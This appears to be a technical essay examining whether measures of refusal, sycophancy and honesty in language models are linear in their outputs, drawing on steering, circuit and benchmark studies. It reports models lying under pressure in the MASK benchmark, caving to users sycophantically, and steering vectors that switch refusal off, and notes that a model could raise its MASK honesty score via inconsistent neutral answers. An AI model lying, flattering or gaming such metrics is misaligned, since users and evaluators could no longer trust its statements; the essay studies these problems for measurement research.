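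The slope of a log-sum-exp with respect to each logit is that token's share of its group's total probability. A small change in the logits therefore changes the refusal metric by approximately a weighted sum of the logit changes. The weights add up to zero, but they vary between prompts. The weight on *Here* is −0.96 on the first prompt and −0.33 on the second, so a component that raises only that logit by the same small amount on both prompts would get about three times as much credit for reducing refusal on the first.

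So the metric is exactly logit-linear only if each group has a single token. It is nearly logit-linear if the same token dominates each group on every prompt and under every intervention in the study. (It also changes linearly if the tokens in a group always rise and fall together, because then their shares stay constant.)

The refusal group often meets this condition. The other group is less likely to, because the first token of a helpful answer depends on the question. That group also contains every token outside the refusal group. For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, $\log n$ is about 12.5, so the bound above guarantees very little.

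One remedy is to compare the refusal openers with a short list of compliant tokens instead. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) used a score of this kind in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* to find which parts of a model produce refusal. With eight tokens in each group, a log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most 2.1. They measured the score before and after each attention and MLP update, in the order the model makes them. These differences add up to the total change in the score even though the score is nonlinear, but each one depends on the updates before it.

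The choice of tokens still matters. Weng and colleagues repeated their analysis with four token lists on three models, and in 11 of the 12 combinations MLPs contributed more than attention to the extra refusal score on harmful prompts. The exception was Qwen3-8B with a list of eight tokens per group, chosen from the model's own responses. In that case, MLPs contributed 7.2 and attention 7.7, compared with 16.7 and −1.9 for the list in the main analysis.

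A vector that only stops the model from opening with *I* would lower a first-token refusal metric without making the model any more likely to help. To avoid this, Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction could act directly on the opening tokens. They then tested the chosen direction on complete responses.

### How well the opening predicts refusal

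In a plot for Gemma 2B, Arditi and colleagues' metric separated harmful instructions from harmless ones. Separating refusals from compliant answers is a harder test, since models sometimes comply with harmful requests.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, provide a harder case. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct respond to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and used a language model and human review to label each response as a refusal or not. The model complied with 37% of the harmful prompts. As a stand-in for refusal, they used the log-probability that the response begins with the three-token string "I can't". They used log-sum-exp to combine the log-probabilities of two spellings, one with a straight apostrophe and one with a curly apostrophe.

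The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals, but the log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The two numbers answer different questions. The 88% describes how the model words its refusals, and takes no account of the compliant responses. AUROC depends on both groups. If the 88% of refusals that fit the phrase had all outranked every compliant case, AUROC would have been at least 0.88, so the unusual refusals can't explain the whole shortfall. Assuming the 88% also holds in the balanced sample, a refusal that does fit the phrase outranks a random compliant case only 73% to 87% of the time. (The lower figure assumes that the other 12% always outrank compliant cases, and the higher one that they never do.)

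The score may not match actual refusals, because some responses may begin with "I can't" and then help anyway, and some refusals may contain the phrase only after the opening, where the score doesn't count it. A researcher who uses the score to explain why the model refuses one harmful prompt and answers another will often be explaining a difference in the responses' opening words instead.

The proxy can even reverse a comparison between models. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them refusals, then measured how often it refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. When they estimated this rate from the probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts, it rose from 81% to 84% after fine-tuning. When another language model judged the actual responses to 200 of those prompts, the rate fell from 85% to about 80%.

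Some of the disagreement may be due to the smaller sample, but the wording of refusals also changed. Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 63% to 98% as measured by the proxy, and from 74% to 97% as measured by the judge. Every refusal in the training data began with "I can't provide this.", so the model learned the phrase along with the behavior. Some of the increase in the proxy's rate therefore came from the model switching to the expected wording.

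### Comparing logits at every position

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, extended the logit difference to whole responses. They studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal states to change its behavior, in this case to switch refusal on or off. They wanted to know which connections inside the model carry the vectors' effect.

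Cheng and colleagues start with a response that the model generated while steered. They feed this text back to the model and find its most likely next token at each position, with and without steering. Where the two tokens differ, the measure is the logit of the steered token minus the logit of the unsteered token. Where the tokens match, the difference would be zero, so they skip the position. They then average the effects over the remaining positions and over all responses. They also ran the method in reverse, starting from unsteered responses.

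Suppose steering turns a refusal into "Here are three steps". At the first position, the comparison might be *Here* against *I*. After "Here", both runs might predict *are*, so that position is excluded. After "Here are", the comparison might be *three* against *some*. Each comparison is a logit difference within one context, so the average is linear in the logits once the text and the token pairs are fixed.

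The researchers used gradients of this measure to rank connections, averaging over ten steering strengths between zero and full. They then built circuits from the top-ranked connections. To test a circuit, they steered the model but reset every connection outside the circuit to its unsteered value. If the logit difference at some position is −3 without steering and 3 with it, a circuit that brings it to 2.1 recovers 5.1 of the 6 units, or 85%. Cheng and colleagues called a circuit faithful if it recovered at least 85% on average. In all three models, about a tenth of the connections was enough:

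| Model | Connections in the circuit | Connections from the steering layer onward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8% |

The connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing.

However, the measure covers more than refusal. The token pairs come from the two runs, so steering moves the logit difference in the same direction by construction at every position the measure includes. A choice between *three* and *some* counts as much as one between *Here* and *I*. For Gemma, 80 steered responses to harmful prompts supplied 10,280 positions, about 129 per response, so nearly all of them must come after the opening. Llama's 83 unsteered refusals supplied only about 7 each. The circuits therefore explain how steering changes the text as a whole, including the decision to refuse.

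Cheng and colleagues were also concerned that the top two tokens might miss some of steering's effect, so they tried a second measure that uses the whole next-token distribution. It is based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $q$ is the steered distribution, $b$ the unsteered one and $p$ the one under test, the measure is

$$\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{constant} + \sum_i (q_i - b_i) \log p_i$$

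This measure rises as $p$ moves away from the unsteered distribution and toward the steered one. On Gemma 2 2B, circuits found with it were about as faithful as those found with the logit difference. Dropping positions where steering had little effect made the result marginally better, but keeping only the most strongly affected positions made it marginally worse.

This second measure is also linear in the logits. The weights $q_i - b_i$ sum to zero because both distributions sum to 1, so replacing each $\log p_i$ with $z_i$ doesn't change the measure. The agreement is evidence that tokens beyond the top two matter little for finding these circuits. Since both measures are linear, it doesn't show how a linear target compares with a nonlinear one.

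### When the first token misleads

The most common first token of a refusal, *I*, also begins "I can help with that", so a measure that uses only the first token can't distinguish this from "I cannot help with that". Comparing the second or third token instead helps only if there are still few alternatives and they share the same preceding context.

Partial compliance is harder, because no single token marks it. Habibi and colleagues' labels included selective refusal, where the model declines only part of a request, and compliance with a disclaimer. A selective refusal can begin like a helpful answer, while a disclaimer can begin like a refusal. People can classify such responses after reading them in full. On 100 responses, human and model labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A judge could also give partial compliance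 a score between 0 and 1, and the average score over sampled responses would still be linear in the output distribution.

A model can also start to answer and then refuse. To evaluate complete responses, Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if its first 512 tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method detects late refusals that use a listed phrase, but it also miscounts compliant responses that contain one. Phrase matching doesn't measure whether a response is harmful, so they also had a safety classifier check each one.

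Late refusal may be uncommon in ordinary chat models. When Cheng and colleagues trained steering vectors on example responses, using only the first 64 tokens of each worked much better than using all 512. They attribute this to refusal usually appearing early in a response.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first token carries little information about refusal. Weng and colleagues found that the refusal signal in these models is weak during the reasoning and strong at the start of the visible answer, so that is where a logit difference has to be measured.

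Even at that position, the logits depend on the reasoning that came before. For one fixed reasoning text, the difference between two openers is logit-linear. An average over the texts the model might write is not logit-linear, because it weights each difference by the text's probability, which also depends on the model's logits. Holding the text fixed restores linearity but leaves out any effect that works by changing the reasoning. This matters because *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in a reasoning model depends on the reasoning text as well as on the internal states that steering changes.

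Matching phrases in the final response is also unreliable. Yang and colleagues labeled 50 responses from the same reasoning model by hand. Phrase matching detected 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84%. Phrase matching never labeled a compliant response as a refusal.

### Which measures of refusal are linear?

The measures in this section differ in which kind of linearity they have, and two of them have neither:

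| Measure of refusal | Linear in the logits? | Linear in the output distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of one refusal opener minus logit of one compliant opener | yes | no |
| Refusal metric | nearly, if one token dominates each group | no |
| Probability that the first token is a refusal opener | no | yes |
| Log-probability of "I can't" | no | no |
| Logit difference averaged over positions | yes, once the text and token pairs are fixed | no |
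| Share of sampled responses that a judge labels as refusals | no | yes |
| Share of prompts refused when the model always picks its likeliest token | no | no |

The last row is a common way to report refusal rates, and Arditi et al., Cheng et al. and Yang et al. all generated responses this way. The verdict on the single most likely response changes only in jumps. Averaging the scores of several sampled responses instead gives an estimate of the expected score.

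A model's inclination to begin a refusal can be written as a linear function of its logits, provided that one token dominates each group of opening tokens, those that begin refusals and those that begin other responses. Training a model to mark every refusal with a special token would help meet this condition. In an existing model, researchers can check it by computing the leading token's share of each group's probability on every prompt. They can't tell from the logits at the first position whether the inclination to begin a refusal also predicts refusal. To test that, they need a sample of complete responses, labeled by a judge, from every model in the comparison, because fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses.

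## Can sycophancy be written as a linear function of outputs?

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviors, and only some measures of these behaviors are linear functions of a model's outputs. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all the experts (94%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about which behaviors count. Model rankings depend on which behavior is tested. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual challenges, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests for excessive validation in personal advice.

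Even if we consider only agreement with a user's position, four definitions lead to four mathematical forms:

| Definition | Form | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the user's answer in a forced choice | difference of two logits | yes |
| Shifts toward the user's opinion | difference of two logit differences | yes, in the logits of both prompts together |
| Caves when the user pushes back | ratio of two averages | no |
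| Agrees with both of two contradictory stances | minimum of two averages | no |

### Picking the user's answer

In the simplest test, the prompt includes the user's opinion and two possible answers, one of which matches it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) uses this test with 300 philosophy questions. Its "sycophancy logit" is the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other. Both answers are single letters that follow the same prompt, so this is exactly the difference between their logits.

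They showed every question in both answer orders because Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias toward option A. Averaging a linear measure over the two orders removes a constant bias. Suppose the bias adds 3 to the logit of A minus the logit of B, and the model's preference for the user's answer adds 1 to the sycophancy logit. The sycophancy logit is then 1 + 3 = 4 when the user's answer is A and 1 − 3 = −2 when it is B, and the average is 1. If we only record the more likely answer, the model picks A both times, so it agrees with the user 50% of the time, as if it had no preference.

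A forced choice also avoids the need to judge generated text. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) used one in 38 languages so that differences in fluency wouldn't distort the comparison. But a forced choice can miss changes in what the model writes. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma with a vector for the role of a skeptic, its response to one opinion changed from flattery to "I must respectfully disagree", but its forced-choice answer stayed the same.

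In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) used the logit of the model's chosen answer as their target. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and at least one fictitious expert who endorsed a wrong answer. They used integrated gradients to divide the logit among the prompt's tokens, then calculated the expert text's share of the positive contributions. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, the average share was higher when the model deferred to the expert than when it answered correctly.

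A better target would be the logit of the expert's answer minus the logit of the correct one, because this would cancel the effect of text that raises the logits of all four letters equally. It would also be the same in both groups, whereas the chosen answer is the expert's in one group and the correct one in the other. The expert's share of the contributions isn't linear with either target, because it discards negative contributions and divides by a total.

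### Shifting toward the user's opinion

A model may pick the user's answer because it would have picked it anyway. To find out, we can ask the same question with the user's opinion ($x_+$) and without it ($x_0$). If $a$ is the user's answer and $b$ the alternative, the shift is

$$S = \big(z_a(x_+) - z_b(x_+)\big) - \big(z_a(x_0) - z_b(x_0)\big)$$

$S$ is a weighted sum of the logits from both prompts, with weights +1, −1, −1 and +1. The weights sum to zero within each prompt, so the output probabilities determine $S$.

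The shift and the forced choice alone can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model prefers the user's answer by 3 with or without the opinion, while another moves from −1 to 2 when the opinion is added. The first model has the higher sycophancy logit, 3 against 2, but its shift is 0 and the second model's is 3.

The difference between the agreement rates on two prompts is likewise linear in the stacked output distributions, but whether the answer changes is not. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's answer changes when a hint such as "Hint: A" is removed from the question. Suppose the hint raises the hinted answer's logit minus the other answer's from −1 to 2. The answer changes, so this counts as sycophancy. A rise from 1 to 4 doesn't count, although the shift is also 3. For activation patching, the paper used a logit measure that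 is 0 if a patch has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the other prompt's logit. The unpatched runs fix both endpoints, so the measure is a linear function of the patched run's logits plus a constant.

Unlike a shift in rates, a ratio of rates is not linear in a model's outputs. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) nudged models toward an answer and away from it, then took the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates at which the models gave that answer. A model that answers *Yes* 10% of the time when nudged toward it and 1% when nudged away scores 1. A model that answers *Yes* 90% of the time either way scores 0. An even mixture of the two has rates of 50% and 45.5%, so it scores 0.04, while a linear score would give the average, 0.5.

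The score also depends on which answer serves as the reference. The first model's *No* rate is 99% when nudged toward *No* and 90% when nudged away, so with *No* as the reference its score is 0.04 instead of 1. Its shift in log odds is 2.4 with either reference. To avoid dividing by zero, Bhalla and Gligorić added $10^{-6}$ to both rates, which caps the score at about 6. One of Mistral Large 3's scores was 5.97, which mostly reflects the constant, since adding $10^{-3}$ instead would have given about 3.

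With many prompts that express different degrees of belief, the shift becomes a slope. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, used 32 prompts for each of 349 propositions. Judge models estimated how probable the user seemed to find the proposition and how probable the response made it sound. Writing these as log odds $x_k$ and $y_k$ for prompt $k$, the ordinary regression slope is

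$$\beta = \sum_k w_k y_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{x_k - \bar{x}}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

The weights depend only on the prompts and sum to zero. With two prompts, the slope is the change in the response divided by the change in the user's apparent belief. The Pander Score is 100 times the average slope over propositions, so a score of 20 means responses move about a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief does.

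The log odds here come from a judge's reading of a complete response, so the slope is linear in the output distribution, not in the model's logits. Even this linearity is slightly inexact, because Botas and colleagues dropped responses when two judges differed by more than 0.2 (about 11% of the time), so the weights depend partly on what the model wrote. In conversation, current flagship models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19.

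Some shifts are reasonable, because a user's claim can be evidence. Botas and colleagues screened out prompts that introduced new evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) instead varied the source of a claim, using a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a more credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus therefore deferred to users less often, but it also rejected many correct suggestions.

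A different baseline can separate deference to the user from responsiveness to any claim. The prompt $x_0$ can attribute the same claim to a neutral third party instead of containing no opinion. $S$ is still linear, and now measures only the extra weight the model gives a claim because it came from the user. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed unsupported claims more often when the claims came from the user.

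### Caving under pushback

In another common test, the user challenges an answer after the model has given it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked factual questions and followed up with doubts such as "are you sure?" They defined the sycophancy rate as

$$\text{caving rate} = \frac{\text{share of conversations that go from correct to wrong}}{\text{share of conversations that start correct}}$$

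Gemma 3 4B went from correct to wrong on 21% of questions and stayed correct on 31%, so it changed about 40% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

If we treat the two answers in a conversation as one long response, the numerator and the denominator are both expected scores. Their ratio is not, as the mixture test shows. Here a coin flip decides which of two models handles each conversation:

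| | Starts correct | Goes from correct to wrong | Caving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| Even mixture | 50% | 9% | 18% |

A linear measure would give the mixture 50%, the average of 10% and 90%. The true figure is 18% because Model 1 produces nine-tenths of the initially correct answers, so its caving rate gets nine times the weight of Model 2's.

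The numerator alone is linear, but it is 9% for both models, even though Model 2 abandons nearly everything it gets right. A researcher can instead collect questions that a model answers correctly, put those answers into the prompt, and measure how often its second answer is wrong. For a fixed list of questions, this rate is an ordinary expected score. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can also compare the logits of the original answer and the user's answer at the second turn. Shapira and colleagues reported the change in log odds as well as the flip rate, because the log odds can shift without changing the final answer.

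A list of the questions a model answers correctly applies only to that model, and an intervention can change which questions are on it. When Genadi and colleagues instructed Gemma to stay truthful, the accuracy of its first answers rose from 52% to 63%. Its caving rates with and without the instruction were therefore measured on different sets of questions.

The wording of the challenge can also change which of two models caves more often. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged correct answers to trivia questions in four ways. Averaged over all four, Qwen2.5-1.5B caved 42% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 43%. But Qwen caved more often when the user simply expressed doubt (50% against 38%), and Llama caved more often when the user claimed to be upset (52% against 38%).

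These rates count only switches to a different, wrong answer. Llama also withdrew 8% of its correct answers without committing to another, compared with 1% for Qwen, so including withdrawals would raise the rates to 51% for Llama and 43% for Qwen. Grading by searching the text for the correct answer would have lowered the measured rates by 18 to 24 percentage points, because models often mention the correct answer while rejecting it.

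### Agreeing with both sides

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 50 items, two opposing stances on each of 25 topics. The topics were matters of taste (cats or dogs), questions of opinion where training might have given the model a preference (remote or office work), common misconceptions, and settled facts such as the shape of the Earth. For each item, Buchan told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation, stated the user's view, asked whether the model agreed, and sampled 20 responses.

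The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it had a stable preference for books. If we tested only the first stance, this preference would look like sycophancy. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with whatever the user said. On seven topics, it agreed with each stance more than 60% of the time, and its average agreement on those topics was 93%.

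Buchan measured sycophancy on a topic as the smaller of the two agreement rates, which is about 10% for books and movies. This measure fails the mixture test. Suppose one model always prefers cats and another always prefers dogs, regardless of the user. Each model always agrees with one stance and never with the other, so both have a minimum of 0%. An even mixture of the two agrees with each stance half the time, so its minimum is 50%, even though neither model defers to the user.

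If the user has no influence, a model's rates of agreement with two contradictory stances add up to at most 100%, so the lower rate can be at most 50%. A model that picks its opinions at random can reach that limit. Buchan's threshold of 60% is safely above it.

A linear alternative to the minimum of the two agreement rates is $r_1 + r_2 - 1$, where $r_1$ is the rate of agreement with a user who prefers cats and $r_2$ is the rate with a user who prefers dogs. If rejecting one stance means preferring the other, the model prefers cats at a rate of $r_1$ with the first user and $1 - r_2$ with the second, so the formula gives the shift caused by reversing the user's opinion. The shift is 0 for the mixture above and 0.8 for a model that agrees with both stances 90% of the time. It never exceeds the minimum, and equals it when the higher rate is 100%. Unlike the minimum, it is also differentiable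 where the two rates are equal.

This alternative is misleading when a model declines to take sides. Agreement on Buchan's sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% under a neutral prompt with no friendly persona. If both rates are 5%, their minimum is also 5%, but the formula gives −0.9, as if the model were contradicting the user.

Buchan also used the minimum to predict how far a steering vector would reduce agreement. The vector was the average internal state before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. The correlation between the minimum and the steering effect was 0.88 across the 25 topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones. Steering reduced agreement on sycophantic items by 89% and agreement with correct factual statements by 14%. Both kinds of agreement started at about 95%, so different starting levels don't explain the gap.

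The 14% is still a harmful side effect, because the vector made the model less willing to affirm true statements. A test with only false statements would have missed it, since the model rarely agreed with those anyway. The evidence comes mainly from one model. When Buchan tried the same kind of steering on Mistral-7B-Instruct, it was too weak for a useful test. Steering also had only a third of the predicted effect on one topic, the ethics of zoos, although the model agreed with the two stances 73% and 87% of the time.

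### One behavior or several?

A linear measure of sycophancy may not be able to replace a nonlinear one, because these definitions may describe different behaviors. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that models represent different forms of sycophancy separately. They compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise for the user, on questions where the model knew the answer. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the activation directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along each direction mainly changed the matching behavior.

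Buchan's vector reduced both kinds of agreement, probably because it came from contrasting agreement with disagreement in general, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues labeled each kind separately.

Forms of sycophancy are more distinct in some models than in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions shared a representation in Gemma but had separate ones in Llama. Using two vectors instead of a combined one reduced the lowest achievable sycophancy rate from 11% to 9% for facts and from 14% to 7% for opinions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deference on facts shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback or excessive validation.

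None of the four definitions covers praise or validation. A judge can score complete responses for these, which gives an expected score, but the result depends on the judge. When Ye and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 descriptions of behavior, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of the average over all 106 experts was 0.96. Averaging several judges' scores gives each response a single, more stable score, so the measure remains linear.

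### Linear measures and linear directions

Sycophancy can be measured linearly even if the model has no internal sycophancy direction. In a forced choice between A and B, the last-layer direction that favors the user's answer is $u_A - u_B$ when that answer is A, and $u_B - u_A$ when it is B. A test in which the user's answer is A as often as B therefore has two opposite directions, which represent the letters rather than sycophancy.

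In earlier layers, several directions can change the same measure. Kelkar and colleagues compared a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers with vectors for three critical roles, including a skeptic and a judge. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17. On average, they still reduced the sycophancy logit 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B. Some of the reduction on Qwen may be a general effect of disturbing the model, because random vectors also lowered the logit.

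A behavior can likewise have a nonlinear measure and a linear direction in the model's activations. The caving rate is a ratio, but Genadi and colleagues trained linear classifiers that distinguished caving from holding firm with up to 99.6% accuracy using Gemma's residual stream. Steering along the classifiers' directions worked best in a small set of attention heads, where it lowered the caving rate from 52% to 25% in Llama 3.2 and from 41% to 34% in Gemma.

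Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for caving to pushback in the residual streams of their two smaller models. In a pilot on Qwen, a direction seemed to separate caving from holding firm with an AUROC of 0.81, but only on the conversations they had used to compute it. With more data and held-out questions, the best AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum they had set in advance. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained pushback with an AUROC of 1.00, so it can find a strong signal.

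Both studies' results may be right. Aamir and Bin Adil read the model's state just before its second answer, so their classifier had to predict whether the model would cave. Genadi and colleagues' labeled examples include the second answer, and a classifier that can use that answer has an easier task.

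## Can honesty be written as a linear function of outputs?

Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs, and a single response usually shows only the statements. To measure honesty, a researcher also needs a second output or other evidence of the model's beliefs. Combining the response with that evidence generally makes the measure nonlinear.

### Accuracy is not honesty

A model is honest if its statements match its beliefs, and accurate if those beliefs match the facts. A model that repeats a popular myth it believes is inaccurate but honest. If it instead believes the myth is false and repeats it to please a client, it is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate.

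Accuracy has a linear form of either kind. On questions with known answers, we can score each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the average is an expected score. In a forced choice between *True* and *False*, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the other is logit-linear. Both work because the researcher knows the correct answer in advance, so the scores and weights don't depend on the model. (Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, needs a different kind of measure.)

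*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers often present accuracy results as evidence of honesty. A model can improve on an accuracy test simply by learning more facts.

The *True* minus *False* logit difference could also measure honesty if we knew what the model believed. A high value is honest when the model believes the claim and dishonest when it disbelieves it. The signs of the weights therefore depend on the model's beliefs, which we have to find out from the model.

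### Comparing two answers

The simplest way to find out is to ask about the same claim in two separate conversations. One prompt asks neutrally, and the model affirms the claim with probability $b$. The other puts pressure on the model to deny the claim, and it affirms the claim with probability $s$. If the model always either affirms or denies, the two answers conflict when exactly one of them affirms, which has probability

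$$b(1-s) + (1-b)s = b + s - 2bs$$

This is a polynomial of degree 2 because it contains the product $bs$. It fails the mixture test in the same way as the contradiction rate for a repeated question, which is the special case $s = b$.

An even mixture of a model that always affirms the claim and one that always denies it has $b = s = 0.5$. Pressure has no effect on this mixture, but its two answers still conflict half the time. We can see where its contradictions come from by rewriting the formula:

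$$b + s - 2bs = (b-s)^2 + b(1-b) + s(1-s)$$

The first term is the squared effect of pressure. The other two are the variances of the two answers, which measure the model's uncertainty in each conversation. For the mixture, the terms are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so all of its apparent dishonesty comes from this uncertainty.

The formula can also miss a real effect. When $b = 0.5$, the contradiction rate is 0.5 for every value of $s$, even if pressure makes the model deny the claim every time. The slope with respect to $s$ is therefore zero, so a linear approximation would also show no effect of pressure.

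The shift $b - s$ avoids both problems. Like the shift toward a user's opinion, it is linear in the output distributions for the two prompts together, but it can't show whether the model had a belief to contradict. The shift is 0.5 both for a model that is sure of the claim but denies it half the time under pressure ($b = 1$, $s = 0.5$) and for a model that has no idea whether the claim is true and always denies it under pressure ($b = 0.5$, $s = 0$).

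If the model is completely sure, the contradiction rate becomes linear. It equals $1 - s$ when $b = 1$ and $s$ when $b = 0$, and both are expected scores on the pressured response. The nonlinearity comes from inferring the belief from outputs that vary.

### How MASK checks for a belief

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, compares answers in this way but first checks that the model has a stable belief. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each centers on a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Human-written pressure prompts give the model a reason to say something false. Some ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to stand by a false statement it made earlier.

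According to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page, the test runs the pressure prompt once and uses three neutral questions to establish the model's belief. The model first answers the main question (for instance, whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths) three times. If its answers differ, it counts as having "no belief". If they agree, it answers two related questions once each, and it also counts as having no belief if those answers don't fit its answer to the main question. Ren and colleagues use the related questions only for true-or-false claims, not for numerical ones.

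A judge model then identifies which version of the claim each response asserts, and a program compares that statement with the belief. The response is labeled "honest" if they match, "lie" if they don't, and "evasive" if the model avoided committing itself under pressure. The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), so evasion and lack of belief count the same as honesty. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

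We can write the lie rate for a true-or-false claim as a formula. If each related answer fits the belief with probability $r$, and the model never evades, then

$$P(\text{lie}) = r^2 \left[\, b^3 (1-s) + (1-b)^3 s \,\right]$$

The score depends jointly on three answers to the main question, two related answers and one answer given under pressure, so its degree rises from 2 to 6. For a numerical claim, the degree is 4. Some examples state the relevant facts in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and then encourage the model to hide them. These examples need no neutral questions, so their lie rate is an ordinary expected score. They make up 27% of the 500 private examples, so a single MASK score averages functionals of different degrees.

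The next table compares the measures for five imaginary models. For all five, related answers always fit ($r = 1$), which isolates the effect of asking the main question three times.

| Model | $b$ | $s$ | Shift | Contradiction rate | MASK lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, lies half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsure, ignores pressure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unsure, always gives in | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
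| Fairly sure, ignores pressure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fairly sure, always gives in | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The check lowers the unsure model's lie rate from 50% to 13%. If the model also guesses on the related questions ($r = 0.5$), the rate falls to 3%. Without random sampling, a model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer to the main question all three times, so only the related questions can reveal that it is unsure.

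The check also misses some lies. Under pressure, the model in the last row always denies what it usually says when asked neutrally. But 27% of the time its three neutral answers don't all agree, and MASK treats it as having no belief in those cases. Making a model's neutral answers less consistent can therefore raise its honesty score without changing anything it says under pressure. A researcher who used this score as a target for attribution could credit a component with honesty because it makes the model's neutral answers less consistent.

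Ren and colleagues also tried leaving out the examples where a model has no belief. That stops inconsistency from counting as honesty, but it gives an unsure model a lie rate of 50% again. Such a model gives three matching answers by chance a quarter of the time, and its pressured answer then conflicts with them half the time. The new measure is also a ratio, like the caving rate for sycophancy, so it isn't a polynomial of any degree.

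### What MASK found

The full results cover 32 models from early 2025 and before. Four of them show how much depends on the scoring rule (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 |
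| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the highest honesty score of all 32 models and also the lowest share of honest answers. It gives almost as many lies as honest answers, which is roughly what guessing would produce on true-or-false claims. A reader commenting on *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong suggested an alternative score that measures honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies combined. By that measure, Llama would score 51% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%.

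The same problem affects the paper's finding about scale. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty scores (−0.60). Small models more often lack a consistent belief, which raises their honesty scores. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded examples without a belief. In their post on *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

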